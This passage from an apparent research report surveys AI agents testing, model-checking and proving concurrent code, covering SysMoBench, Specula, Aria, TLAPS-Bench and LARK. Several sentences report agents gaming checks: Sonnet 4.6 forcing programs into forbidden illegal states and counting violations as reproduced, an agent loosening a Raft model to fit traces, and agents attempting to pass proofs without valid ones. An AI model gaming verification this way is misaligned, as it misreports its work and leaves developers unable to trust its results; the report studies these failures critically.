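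| MySQL | 13 of 2,127 (0.61%) | 1 of 550 (0.18%) | 4 of 560 (0.71%) |
| DuckDB | 0 of 236,185 | 42 of 57,591 (0.07%) | 47 of 100,794 (0.05%) |
| SQLite | 0 of 388,282 | 4 of 126,774 (0.003%) | 6 of 52,276 (0.01%) |

The models' rates are mostly higher, but with so few flaky tests, the differences for MySQL could easily be due to chance. Of the 115 flaky tests that the models wrote, 72 depended on the order of database rows without specifying that order in the query. Only 9 had a concurrency problem, but that number is probably too low, because a test that fails once in 200 runs has only a 14% chance of failing at least once in 30 runs.

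A second experiment suggests that models copy flakiness from existing tests into new ones. The researchers gave the existing C++ tests a line that fails at random half the time, then asked the models for more tests. GPT-4o copied the line into 42% of its new tests for MySQL and 69% for SAP HANA, and Mistral copied it into 58% and 78%. If a team's tests are full of fixed sleeps, its coding agent may well add more, although the experiment didn't test this.

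Tests in real projects show a similar pattern, but the evidence is weaker because it comes from a tool's warnings, not observed failures. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) used a static analyser to look for signs of flakiness in open-source tests, and found a rate of 0.435 in agents' tests compared with 0.301 in human-written ones. The gap came mainly from random values and file access. Patterns of waiting for asynchronous work were slightly rarer in the agents' tests (1.4% against 1.9%).

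### How often do agents hide a failure?

No published study seems to have measured how often coding agents suppress a flaky failure instead of fixing it. The nearest evidence is about changes to tests in general. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, 2026) examined 114,134 merged pull requests in Java projects. Pull requests made with an agent's help added tests more often than purely human ones and modified or deleted existing tests less often. Their odds of deleting a test were 23% to 49% lower.

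This is some evidence that agents don't routinely delete tests that get in their way. But an agent can hide a failure by changing one number in an assertion, and a count of modified tests doesn't distinguish that from a legitimate correction. The data also include only changes that maintainers accepted, so they leave out any crude suppression that a reviewer caught.

Acceptance of a repair is weak evidence that it works. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) reran 30 merged pull requests in which agents had tried to make software faster. Only 18 delivered the promised improvement, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Of the 30 changes, 14 also altered the program's behaviour on inputs that no test covered. The absence of a rare race is harder to measure than speed.

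## Can AI build formal models that expose what tests miss?

AI can build formal models that expose what tests miss, even for large existing systems. In July 2026 researchers reported that AI agents had built formal models of 48 open-source systems and found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. A *formal model* is a precise description of the steps a program can take, which a model checker can explore in every order within stated bounds. Experts used to need months to write one for a single real system, while the agents took a median of under four hours and $57 per system. However, the checker explores the model and never runs the program, so its results are only as reliable as the match between the two, and an agent can make a poor match look good.

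### A lock in TLA+

The most common language for formal models of concurrent systems is TLA+. Amazon has used it since 2011 for services such as DynamoDB, according to Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* Here is a lock in TLA+, simplified from a model that an AI agent wrote for the Asterinas operating system and that Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, reproduce:

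```
VARIABLES held, pos

Init == held = FALSE /\ pos = [t \in Threads |-> "outside"]

Acquire(t) == /\ pos[t] = "outside"
              /\ held = FALSE
              /\ held' = TRUE
              /\ pos' = [pos EXCEPT ![t] = "inside"]

Release(t) == /\ pos[t] = "inside"
              /\ held' = FALSE
              /\ pos' = [pos EXCEPT ![t] = "outside"]

Next == \E t \in Threads : Acquire(t) \/ Release(t)

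MutualExclusion ==
    Cardinality({t \in Threads : pos[t] = "inside"}) <= 1
```

`/\` means "and", and `\/` means "or". The two *state variables* record whether the lock is taken and where each thread is. `Acquire` and `Release` are *actions*. Lines with a prime mark (') give a variable's new value, and the other lines are conditions for taking the step. `Next` allows any thread to take either action whenever its conditions hold. The last definition is an invariant requiring that at most one thread is inside at a time.

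TLC, the standard model checker for TLA+, also needs a configuration file that sets the number of threads and lists the properties to check. With two threads, TLC finds three states (neither thread inside, only the first inside, only the second inside), and the invariant holds in all of them.

An action in the model happens all at once, so whoever writes the model decides where threads can interrupt each other. Asterinas tests and takes its lock with one indivisible instruction, so a single `Acquire` action is right. Suppose the code instead tested the lock in one step and took it in the next, like the faulty version of the hand-written `busy` lock. A faithful model would need two actions, and TLC would find a violation in four steps: thread A sees a free lock, thread B sees a free lock, A takes it, and B takes it. If the model combined both steps into a single action, TLC would find no violation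 even though the code still had the bug.

### Reciting the textbook

Language models can write TLA+ that looks right much more easily than they can write TLA+ that matches a particular program. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, a May 2026 post by the researchers behind the 48-system search, describes asking Claude for a model of Etcd, a distributed database. Etcd uses Raft, a method for keeping identical copies of a log on several servers even if some crash. Claude's model passed the syntax check and ran in TLC, but it was essentially the one from the appendix of the original Raft paper, with little specific to Etcd.

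Their benchmark, SysMoBench, is designed to tell these apart. A language model receives the source code of one of eleven systems and writes a TLA+ model of it. The benchmark checks whether the result is valid TLA+, runs in TLC, matches the real program and satisfies human-written invariants. The researchers test the match through *trace validation*, which means adding logging to the program, running it and checking whether the TLA+ model allows the recorded steps.

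In the 2025 tests, all four language models did well on the Asterinas lock. On Etcd, which has about ten times as much code, three of the four could not write valid TLA+ when prompted directly. Claude Sonnet 4 could, but only 8% of Etcd's logged actions matched the TLA+ model it wrote. By May 2026, the leading language models scored nearly 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on matching the program and 41% on the invariants.

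An AI-written model can allow states that the program never enters, or rule out states that it does enter. Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers, did both. When a server changes its vote in an election, ZooKeeper replaces the old vote with the new one, but Claude's model kept both, which allowed states that never occur in the program. When a ZooKeeper server receives a message from a later election round, it first moves to that round and then processes the message. Claude merged the two steps into a single condition, so its model rejected all such messages, ruling out the states that follow from them.

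Even these scores may overstate AI's ability. *Review SysMoBench*, on emptysqua.re, points out that the instructions for Etcd list which actions to include and which to leave out, and that a person who had decided this would have already done most of the work.

### From code to a reproduced bug

The system that searched the 48 projects gives agents a way to discover such errors. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Specula*, built it on coding agents such as Claude Code. It works like this:

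1. Agents read the code, comments, bug reports and past fixes, and write down invariants, with evidence for each.
2. They write a TLA+ model of the code that includes only what the invariants depend on. For a hash table, they model the slots but leave out the hash function. They also write simplified versions for particular scenarios, for example one without crashes, so that TLC has fewer states to explore.
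3. They add logging to the program, run it and use trace validation to compare the model with the recorded runs. If a run doesn't fit, they repair the model or the logging.
4. TLC explores the model, first trying every sequence of actions up to some length and then long random ones.
5. For each violation, the agents write a test that forces the real program through the same sequence, mostly by adding delays. They may not put the program into an illegal state by hand or change its logic. If the test doesn't reproduce the problem, they look for a mistake in the model.

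The invariants written in the first step have to allow for a project's deliberate departures from the textbook algorithm. In standard Raft, an entry counts as committed only once a majority of servers have saved it to disk. MongoDB can be set to require only that a majority hold it in memory, which is faster. Checking MongoDB against the textbook rule would have reported as a violation something its developers had chosen to allow. The agents found the change in the project's history and wrote a weaker invariant.

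The last step filters out many false alarms. Of the violations that reached it, 47.5% were real bugs, and the agents traced 48.8% to mistakes in the model or its invariants. Before this step, then, a violation in an AI-written model is about as likely to be a false alarm as a bug. The agents also had to repair their models for all 48 systems and revise invariants for 36.

### What the search found

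Model checking found 200 of the 249 bugs, and the agents noticed the rest while reading and modelling the code. Half of the sequences that led to a violation had nine steps or fewer, and 90% had at most 18. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that most concurrency bugs need only a few accesses in a particular order, although one step of a TLA+ model can represent many instructions.

The researchers reported 89 bugs to developers, who have so far confirmed 68 and fixed 24. Four projects account for 46 of the confirmed bugs, and developers have not confirmed any of the 15 bugs in MongoDB. Cheng and colleagues write that Specula reports no false positives, meaning that it reproduced every reported violation in the real program. This is strong evidence that the behaviour is possible, but whether it is a bug also depends on whether the developers meant to uphold the invariant.

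One of the confirmed bugs is a deadlock in libgomp, the library that runs OpenMP programs compiled with GCC. It had been there since 2021. The library makes threads wait at a barrier until all of them have arrived and all outstanding tasks are done, and a waiting thread can wake up to run a task. Some tasks count as finished only when another thread, possibly one outside the group, signals that they are. The deadlock happens like this:

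1. Every thread in the group reaches the barrier and goes to sleep.
2. An outside thread then signals that a task is finished, and the library wakes a sleeping thread because there is more work to do.
3. This wake-up path doesn't set the flag for pending tasks, so the woken thread sees no work and goes back to sleep.
4. The work remains in the queue, and no thread can leave the barrier.

A second wake-up path, which the library uses when a program creates a new task, does set the flag. To trigger the deadlock, a test would therefore have to make the outside signal arrive after every thread had gone to sleep. After TLC found the sequence, Specula added a delay to the outside thread, and the program deadlocked every time.

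The libgomp developers had asked for help with a new, faster barrier, and the search found a bug in that too. It took about six hours of computing and an hour and a half of human review.

### How much of this is the language model?

Cheng and colleagues compared Specula with plain Claude Code on five systems, using the same prompts. They also tried Claude Code with the official TLA+ tools, and Specula with weaker language models.

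| Set-up | Language model | Bugs found | Score on SysMoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Claude Code | Opus 4.8 | 2 | 81% |
| Claude Code with TLA+ tools | Opus 4.8 | 3 | 82% |
| Specula | Opus 4.8 | 62 | 100% |
| Specula | Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 93% |
| Specula | Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 47% |

Access to TLC barely helped. Specula's agents also had a procedure for finding out where their models were wrong, and they checked more invariants and more scenarios. Because the set-ups differ in all these ways at once, the comparison doesn't show which matters most. The budgets were unequal too. Specula cost 5 to 37 times as much as the plain agent, depending on the system, and part of its lead may come from the extra work that money bought. (The 100% is also a little less impressive than it looks, since largely the same researchers built Specula and the benchmark.)

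Specula depends heavily on a strong language model. With Sonnet 4.6, each run cost 61% as much but found a sixth as many bugs, so the cost per bug rose from about $16 to $59. Sonnet also tried to reproduce 39 false violations. It correctly gave up on 33, but in the other six cases it forced the running program into an illegal state, which the instructions forbid, and then counted the violation as reproduced. Cheng and colleagues did not see this with Opus 4.8.

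### Making the model fit

Trace validation checks whether the formal model allows what the program did. An agent can always pass by loosening the model, because a model that allows everything fits every trace. For example, if an agent deletes the condition `held = FALSE` from `Acquire` in the lock model at the start of this section, every recorded run of a real lock still fits.

This happened with the Raft code in the database Kudu. In Raft, one server leads and sends log entries to the others, which delete their own entries only where they conflict with the leader's. To make its model fit one recorded run, the agent changed the model so that a server always overwrites the end of its log with whatever arrives. Suppose a server holds five committed entries and a delayed message containing only the third arrives. In the loosened model, the server would drop the fourth and fifth, though Raft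 must never lose a committed entry.

Specula caught the mistake by running TLC on the repaired model with an invariant that no two servers may disagree about a committed entry. Loosening a model makes traces fit but tends to break invariants, while tightening it does the opposite. For example, a model in which only thread A can take the lock satisfies mutual exclusion, but it doesn't fit a recorded run in which thread B takes the lock. Requiring an agent's model to pass both checks therefore makes it much harder for the agent to cheat.

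An agent could still make a faulty model pass, because it also writes the invariants and the logging. It could weaken an invariant until the invariant always holds, or alter the logging so that the traces fit the model, as emptysqua.re warns. Specula requires evidence from the code or its history before an agent may revise an invariant, but an agent also judges that evidence.

A model can also pass both checks because of an honest mistake. The faulty lock, for example, is tested in one step and taken in the next, but a model might do both in a single action. In nearly every recorded run, no other thread acts between the two steps, so the traces fit the model. Mutual exclusion holds in the model, so TLC reports no violation, and the race goes unnoticed. Trace validation could expose the merged steps in the ZooKeeper model because real elections regularly pass through the states that model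 left out, but a rare race seldom appears in a trace, for the same reason it seldom appears in a test. Specula's agents are supposed to follow the code's steps when they write actions, which makes this mistake less likely, but the two checks can't be relied on to reveal it.

### What a clean result means

If TLC finishes without reporting a violation, that result applies only to these invariants, in this model, within these bounds, and each limit can hide a bug.

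The invariants cover only what somebody thought to require. Almost all of Specula's concern things that must never happen, and only 0.9% are *liveness* properties, which require that something eventually does happen, for example that a waiting thread gets the lock. TLC's deadlock check catches some liveness failures. Language models also do worse on liveness. In the 2025 SysMoBench results, the formal models they wrote violated 42% of the liveness properties and 8% of the others.

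The formal model may leave out the part of the program that contains the bug, or describe it wrongly. It also treats each action as indivisible and immediately visible to every thread, so it can't show store buffering unless its author adds queues of delayed writes. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a model can differ from the code in ways that no check catches, and that any bug that depends on such a difference will go undetected.

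TLC visited 393 million distinct states in one part of CometBFT, a system that keeps copies of a ledger consistent, but it could check every reachable state in only a few of Specula's models. For most of them, a clean result means that TLC found no violation within a certain number of steps and a limited number of events such as crashes, or in the random sequences it tried.

Even so, a clean result from TLC is much better evidence than a clean test run, because TLC checks rare schedules as well as common ones. A violation that Specula has reproduced in the program is better evidence still, because it holds even if the model is inaccurate.

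### Writing TLA+ from a description

Engineers often want to check a design before anyone has written the code. There are then no traces to compare with, and the language model has to work from an English description. The best results so far are far from reliable.

*TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) gave language models descriptions of 100 systems for which people had already written TLA+ models. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote valid TLA+ for 87 of them, but only 16 passed the TLC model checker with the original configuration file. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 10 that passed, and GPT-5 had 4. Across all three, 25% of attempts passed on the simplest systems and 2% on the rest.

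How low the scores are depends a good deal on the prompt and the grading. The three language models gave 300 answers to prompts that listed the required names, and another 300 to prompts that didn't. The last three rows all grade the second set:

| What counts as correct | Share of 300 answers |
|---|---|
| Passes TLC, when the prompt lists the required names | 18.7% |
| Passes TLC, without the names | 10.0% |
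| Also changes state and checks a property about behaviour | 4.0% |
| Also passes a "mutation test" | 1.7% |

TLC looks up each invariant by the name in the configuration file, which the language model isn't given. A correct formal model that calls its invariant `MutualExclusion` therefore fails if the file lists it as `Safe`. Opus 4.5's score rose from 16% to 26% when it was given the names.

Other answers should not have passed. Of the 30 that passed without the names, nine described systems in which nothing ever happens, so no invariant could fail after the start. Another nine checked only that variables held the right kind of value, for example that `held` was either true or false.

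The last row of the table is hard to interpret. The mutation test replaces each invariant with `TRUE` and counts an answer as meaningful if TLC then reports an error. But a model that satisfies an invariant also satisfies `TRUE`, so weakening the invariant should never cause an error in itself. An error probably means the replacement broke some other part of the answer, so 4.0% is a safer low estimate than 1.7%.

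The scores may reflect memory, since the original TLA+ models are public. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, October 2026) tested this by changing the names in 111 tasks, as Sultan and colleagues had done with their own tasks. Opus 4.8's score fell from 28% to 18% and GPT-5's from 9% to 7%.

Most of that drop came from the grading. In 78 of the tasks, the configuration file required at least one name that was missing from the description. A conventional name such as `TypeOK` can be guessed, but not `Octvcq`, its replacement in one task. Bisharat and colleagues therefore regraded the answers by behaviour, checking whether each allowed exactly the same sequences of states as the original. On the 90 tasks where this was possible, Opus 4.8 fell only from 38.4% to 35.3%, a difference that chance could explain, and GPT-5 stayed at 10.9%.

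Even a real drop in score after renaming wouldn't prove that a model had memorised the answers. The researchers trained two copies of each of two smaller language models, each copy on a different half of the tasks, so they knew which tasks each had seen. Training on a task raised the success rate by about eight points. But renaming also lowered one model's score by 4.9 points on tasks it had never seen, apparently because random names are harder to work with. The other model's score on unseen tasks fell by 1.3 points, which could be chance. Opus 4.8's results are compatible with no memorisation or with memorisation that added a few points to its score. The behaviour grade is the best available estimate of skill at this task, and it puts Opus 4.8 at a little under 40%, mostly on small formal models.

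### Checking a design before writing the code

The language model in *CIR+CVN* (Zhang and Liu, April 2026) has a less demanding task than writing TLA+. It turns a plain-language requirement into a concurrency design that gives every lock, variable and signal a unique name, states which lock protects which variable, and numbers each thread's steps. An analyser therefore doesn't have to work out whether two names refer to the same lock, as it does with ordinary source code.

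A program checks the design against 61 rules and translates it into a *Petri net*, a diagram in which tokens move between places. A free lock is a place with one token. A thread that takes the lock removes the token, and no other thread can take the lock until the token is back. If no token can move and some thread hasn't finished, the design can deadlock. The checker explores every reachable arrangement of tokens, and if it finds an error, it gives the language model the numbered steps that led to it.

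One of the test designs has a worker that waits for a signal and a notifier that sends it. If the notifier sends the signal before the worker starts waiting, the signal is lost and the worker waits forever. The proper repair is for the notifier to set a flag and the worker to check it before waiting. But a language model could also prevent the lost signal by producing a design that never sends one. Zhang and Liu therefore accept a design only if it can still reach stated goals, such as "the worker finishes". This check rejected two repairs that had passed every other check. In one, the language model had moved a signal into a branch that never ran, so one thread could never finish.

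The evidence comes from nine small designs, each with at most 218 states. The checker found the planted problem in all six faulty designs and raised no false alarms on the three sound ones. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all five of the definite errors within two rounds. The sixth problem shows a weakness in the acceptance rule. In that design, two threads can block each other forever while a third keeps running. The system warns about this but accepts the design, because the program as a whole never stops and each goal is reachable on at least one schedule.

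The guarantee also covers only the design. The language model writes the program separately from the same requirement, and Zhang and Liu check only that it compiles. They used Rust, whose compiler doesn't prevent deadlocks, so the program could contain one that the checked design avoids. Trace validation against the design could catch some of these differences if they occurred in the recorded runs.

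## Can AI prove concurrent code correct, and what must still be trusted?

AI agents can now write machine-checked proofs about concurrent programs, including some that take human experts days. In July 2026 researchers reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had proved all 4,257 lemmas (intermediate theorems) in the core of Iris, a logic for reasoning about concurrent programs, but people had already worked out which lemmas to prove and in what order. Agents do less well when they have to find the argument themselves. In November 2026 the best model proved 31 of 70 properties of designs taken mostly from real systems.

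A proof covers every schedule, which no number of test runs can do. But it proves only one statement about one description of the program and the machine, and people still have to judge whether the statement and the description are right.

### An invariant that every step preserves

Suppose a lock protects the two-thread counter. Each thread takes the lock, loads the counter, increments the value, stores it and releases the lock. The goal is to prove that the counter holds 2 once both threads have finished.

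An invariant is a property that holds in every reachable state. A proof usually needs an *inductive* invariant, which meets two conditions:

- It holds in the starting state.
- If it holds in some state, it still holds after any step that any thread can take from there.

Every schedule is a sequence of steps from the starting state, so a property that meets both conditions holds throughout every schedule, and nobody has to list the schedules to prove it.

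The goal itself is true in every reachable state, but it isn't inductive. Imagine a state in which A has finished, the counter holds 1, and B holds the lock and is about to store 1. The goal holds there, because B hasn't finished yet. Then B stores its 1 and finishes, and the counter holds 1 instead of 2. The real program never gets into that state, but nothing in the goal excludes it. The proof has to add facts that do:

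1. A thread holds the lock from when it takes it until it releases it, and only one thread can hold the lock at a time.
2. The counter equals the number of threads that have stored.
3. If a thread has loaded but not yet stored, its register holds the counter's current value, or one more if the thread has already incremented it.

All three facts are true at the start. Taking or releasing the lock changes neither the counter nor a register. A load copies the counter into the register and an increment adds one to the register, so fact 3 stays true after both. Because of fact 3, a store raises the counter by exactly one. It also adds one to the number of threads that have stored, so fact 2 stays true. A store could make fact 3 false only for another thread that had loaded and not yet stored, and by fact 1 there is no such thread. Once both threads have finished, both have stored, so by fact 2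 the counter holds 2.

Without the lock, fact 1 no longer holds, and the proof fails at the store. If B has loaded 0 when A stores 1, B's register no longer matches the counter. This mismatch is how the increment gets lost.

The same argument works for any number of threads, with that number in place of 2. The difficulty is in finding the extra facts.

### Memory that has an owner

A single invariant covering all the variables in a large program would be unwieldy. *Concurrent separation logic* instead treats the right to use memory as something a thread can own. The formula c ↦ 1 means that address c holds 1 and that a thread owning the formula may read and write c. The formula P ∗ Q means that P and Q hold for separate pieces of memory. Two threads can't both own c ↦ 1, because they would own the same piece of memory.

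If thread A needs only P and thread B needs only Q, each thread can have its own proof that does not involve the other. The two proofs together cover every schedule, because neither thread can access the other's memory.

Both threads need the counter, so the lock owns it when neither thread is using it. A thread that takes the lock receives c ↦ n for some number n, and has to give it back when it releases the lock. If a thread uses the counter without the lock, the proof can't continue, because the thread doesn't own the memory. A finished proof therefore rules out data races on the counter.

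The lock's rule guarantees only that the counter holds some number, so the proof doesn't yet show that the total is 2. Iris adds *ghost state*, bookkeeping that exists in the proof but not in the running program. A gets a ghost number a and B gets a ghost number b, both initially 0, and the lock's rule becomes c ↦ a + b. The lock owns half of each ghost number, and each thread owns the other half of its own. Changing a ghost number requires both halves, so only A can change a, and only while it holds the lock. After A stores its result, it must set a to 1 before releasing the lock, or the rule would be false. When both threads have finished, their halves show that a = 1 and b = 1, so the counter holds 2.

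Iris can also handle programs without locks. *Iris in Lean* (de Medeiros, Soeser and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a counter. A thread reads the current value, then uses an instruction that stores the new value only if the counter hasn't changed in the meantime. If it has changed, the thread starts again. Iris lets a thread use shared memory for a single indivisible step, such as this instruction, provided that the step leaves the invariant true.

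The usual specification for this counter is that it never goes down. If the counter is at least n before a thread increments it, it must be at least n + 1 afterwards. This specification permits lost increments. A faulty version could give up instead of retrying when another thread has changed the counter. The counter can only have gone up, so it is still at least n + 1, and a proof that the faulty version meets the specification would be valid. Yet two threads could each call it once and raise the counter by only 1. A specification with a ghost number for each thread would expose the mistake.

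An Iris proof establishes a statement inside the logic, and another theorem, called *adequacy*, turns it into a statement about how the program runs. In a sorting example, de Medeiros and colleagues use adequacy to conclude that the program never gets stuck on a meaningless operation and returns the right answer if it terminates. The condition that it terminates is important for concurrent programs. If A never released the lock, B would wait forever, but a proof of this kind could still succeed because the program would never produce a wrong total. Researchers have also used Iris to prove that programs make progress, but most Iris proofs don't cover this.

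### All 4,257 lemmas

Iris has been under development for more than ten years, mostly in Coq (now called Rocq), a *proof assistant*. People write proofs in it, and a small program at its core checks every step. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, tested whether an agent could write those proofs instead. Their system, Aria, works like this:

1. It deletes the human proof of a lemma but keeps the statement, the definitions and the rest of the file.
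2. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, reads the file and writes a proof.
3. Coq checks the proof. If a step fails, the agent gets the line number, the error message and what remained to be proved at that point.
4. The agent tries again, up to 30 times.

The agent had no internet access and couldn't look up the deleted proofs in the project's history. Aria also checked that the agent had not changed the lemma's statement.

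| Library | Lemmas | Proved | Proved on first attempt | Most retries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris core | 4,257 | All | 79% | 28 |
| RustBelt (Rust's libraries) | 217 | All | 73% | 13 |
| reglang (no concurrency) | 318 | All | 76% | 6 |
| New parts of Iris in Lean | 72 | All | 90% | 1 |

The Iris core took about 380 hours of model time, including nearly five hours for one lemma. Earlier AI systems for Coq had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems they tried, which were mostly about programs without concurrency. On reglang, they proved barely one in eight.

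Most of the 4,257 lemmas are about the logic itself, such as how ghost state behaves and what follows from P ∗ Q. They are difficult and useful, but a model that can prove them has not shown that any particular server or database is free of races.

The 217 RustBelt lemmas are closer to real code. Safe Rust's guarantee depends on the `unsafe` blocks in its libraries, and RustBelt aims to prove some of the most important ones correct, including those in the types that provide locks. An `Arc` is a shared pointer that counts its users so that the last one can free the memory. The lemmas for copying and discarding an `Arc` were among the hardest. A mistake in either operation could cause a use-after-free error like the one o3 found in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code.

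Opus 4.7 may have seen the published proofs of the Iris core and RustBelt lemmas in training. Kan and colleagues reply that, apart from trivial one-line proofs, Aria's proofs differ from these. This is good evidence against word-for-word copying, but a model could remember the idea behind a proof and write it out differently.

The 72 lemmas in Lean, another proof assistant, are a better test because nobody had yet proved them in Lean. The agent did better on these than on the 49 corresponding lemmas in Coq, where it proved 76% on the first attempt. Kan and colleagues attribute the difference to the Lean version splitting the proof into smaller steps. But the Coq proofs of the same mathematics were public, so the agent may have translated ideas it had already seen.

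Someone who needs one of these proofs can use it even if the model remembered it, because Coq has checked it. But whether the model remembered the proof matters for predicting how well it would do on a new program, for which no human proof exists.

The supplied statements probably helped Aria more than any memory of the proofs. The developers of Iris spent years deciding what to define and which lemmas would lead to the theorems they wanted. Aria was given the resulting statements, so it never had to make those decisions. Kan and colleagues leave writing specifications to future work.

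The choice of model matters mainly for long proofs. Opus 4.7 and the open model Kimi K2.6 both proved all 40 lemmas with short proofs, though Kimi took about seven times as long. Kimi often failed when a proof needed more than about fifty lines, while Opus reliably wrote proofs of more than two hundred.

### When agents must find the invariant

*TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents much less help. An agent receives a TLA+ model of a system and a property to prove. It has to find an inductive invariant, divide the argument into lemmas and prove them all. A program, the TLA+ Proof System (TLAPS), checks the result. The agent can first test a guess with a model checker, which often finds a counterexample in seconds, so the agent can avoid trying to prove something false.

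One task concerns Etcd's version of Raft, in which a majority vote elects a leader for each numbered term. The property to prove is that no two servers lead in the same term. As with the counter, this property is not inductive, because it allows a state in which one server is leading and another has just collected enough votes to lead in the same term.

The agent's proof adds the facts that every leader has votes from a majority and that no server votes for two candidates in one term. With five servers, a majority is at least three, so any two majorities share at least 3 + 3 − 5 = 1 server. In a given term, that server voted for only one candidate, so any two leaders must be the same server.

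Cheng and colleagues tested four models on 70 such properties from 12 TLA+ models, with three runs each. At the highest reasoning effort, the results were:

| Model | Proved, out of 70 | Cost of all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31 (44%) | $329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 (43%) | $1,086 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15 (21%) | $5,602 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 (10%) | $31 |

A property counts as proved if at least one of the three runs succeeded. TLAPS can check whether each attempt is valid, which ordinary tests often can't do for concurrent programs, so the only downside of extra attempts is their cost. GPT-6.1 Sol's proofs cost about $11 per proved property, including failed attempts.

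The 44% understates what agents can do with TLA+ models in general. The full collection has 265 properties, and before this test Cheng and colleagues removed the ones that had become too easy. Agents had already proved most of the removed properties, which include properties of several database logs that people had model-checked heavily but never proved.

However, 20 of Sol's 31 proofs come from just two of the 12 TLA+ models, one of a cache protocol and one of a hash table. For Etcd, Sol proved that leaders are unique and that the servers' logs match in the way Raft requires. It failed to prove that servers agree on committed entries and never lose them, which matters most to people storing data in Etcd.

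Most failed attempts were incomplete proofs. Often the agent had not found a strong enough invariant, or had proved some useful lemmas without connecting them to the goal. In hundreds of other failed attempts, the agent gave the whole problem to an automatic solver without breaking it down.

In writing a proof, a good idea can matter more than persistence. Two of the properties concern leadership in ZooKeeper. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote about 13,000 lines of proof, describing messages, snapshots and histories in detail, and ran out of its budget. GPT-6 Astra treated both a recorded vote and an acknowledgement still travelling over the network as support for a leader. It then had to show only that each step of the program preserves that support, and it proved both properties.

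Some agents tried to pass without a valid proof, so the benchmark's software fixes the statement in advance and re-checks every submission in a clean environment.

The work also exposed 46 problems in the TLA+ models or their properties, of which 35 now have fixes. For example, a model of MongoDB's transactions allowed one transaction to use two routers and read data from two points in time. Model checking had missed this because the configuration had only one router. A proof would not be limited to one router, so it would have had to cover this case.

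### One missing barrier

Proofs are also starting to cover AI-written GPU kernels, which developers normally accept after comparing their outputs with those of a trusted version. *LARK* presents a system of the same name that uses agents to write the proofs and Lean to check them. Its main example is a kernel of about 300 lines, written by a language model, that multiplies two matrices. Groups of 32 threads each calculate one part of the result, working through the input in slices:

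```
for each slice of the input:
    copy my share of the slice into shared memory
    barrier            // wait until everyone has finished writing
    multiply, using the whole slice
    barrier            // wait until everyone has finished reading
```

If the language model leaves out the second barrier, a fast thread can start copying the next slice over numbers that a slower thread is still reading, much like the race that Wu and colleagues found in FlashMLA. But on a particular GPU, all 32 threads may always finish reading before any of them writes again, in which case the kernel passes every test. NVIDIA's rules don't guarantee this order, so another GPU or a software update could change it.

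NVIDIA made one such change after version 9.0 of its CUDA software, when it removed the behaviour that kept neighbouring threads in step without a barrier. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) points to a widely cited GPU programming tutorial that relies on that behaviour.

LARK divides the kernel's execution into *phases*, each running from one barrier to the next. For each thread u, it works out W(u), the set of memory locations that u writes during the phase, and R(u), the set that it reads. For every two different threads u and v in the same phase, Lean must accept a proof that

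W(u) ∩ W(v) = ∅ and W(u) ∩ R(v) = ∅.

In words, no two threads write to the same place, and no thread reads what another one writes.

With both barriers in place, the threads write to shared memory in one phase, each to its own locations, and only read from it in the next. Without the second barrier, the threads read one slice and write the next in the same phase. If thread 5 writes to a location that thread 6 reads, W(5) ∩ R(6) is not empty and no valid proof exists. LARK then rejects the kernel, regardless of which thread was faster in a test, and reports two threads and a location where they conflict.

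This check also makes the rest of the proof much easier. If the sets don't overlap, the order of the threads' steps within a phase can't affect the result, so the proof can treat the threads as if they ran one after another and still hold for every schedule. A model checker can skip schedules that differ only in the order of independent steps for the same reason. Driscoll and colleagues rely on a similar fact in their checker, Volta, and have proved it in a proof assistant. LARK takes its version from earlier research without proving it in Lean.

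Agents then write a proof that the kernel computes the same function as a short reference program for every input. The tests covered 12 simple kernels and five more complicated ones, all written in PTX, NVIDIA's low-level language. GLM 5.3 completed proofs for 10 of the simple kernels, and Opus 5.5 for all five complicated ones. In the two failures, the agent ran out of money or attempts before it found a proof, which does not show that the kernels are wrong.

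The researchers tested whether LARK would accept faulty code by making 42 altered versions of verified kernels, each with one mistake. LARK rejected all 42, including six with a barrier removed or moved.

LARK also verified nine of ten kernels from popular open-source projects. The tenth, from llm.c, contained a real data race. When a thread's loop runs past the end of a row, the thread reads the row's last cell instead and discards the value. Another thread may be writing to that cell at the same moment. The result doesn't depend on the discarded value, so comparing outputs would not reveal the race. LARK rejected the kernel because its rule forbids any overlap, harmful or not. It verified the kernel after a one-line change removed the unnecessary read.

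The researchers had to rewrite the nine successfully verified kernels into a form that LARK accepts, and for eight of them they also changed what the code does. Some changes are minor, such as storing an index in 32 bits instead of 64, but others are larger. One kernel normally works with numbers compressed to four bits, and the verified version leaves out the decompression. LARK also rejects kernels that use atomic operations or copy data in the background, so it can't yet handle many of the techniques that make concurrent code difficult.

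### What each proof takes for granted

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs suits language models because it doesn't matter if they make things up, since the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent has to try again. This is a strong reason to trust the proof, but the checker can't establish that the statement expresses what anybody wanted, or that the real machine behaves like the one in the proof. People have to judge these and any other assumptions the check relies on, which together form the proof's *trust boundary*.

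| Proofs | Specification | Description of the machine | Match with the real code | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aria, on RustBelt | Rust's library types are safe to use | A small model language for the core of Rust | The model versions of the library types behave like the real ones | Coq |
| TLAPS-Bench | The chosen property is the one that users need | Each action happens all at once | The TLA+ model describes the system correctly | TLAPS and several solvers |
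| LARK | The Lean version of the reference program is right | A simplified GPU with exact arithmetic | The rewritten kernel behaves like the original | Lean |

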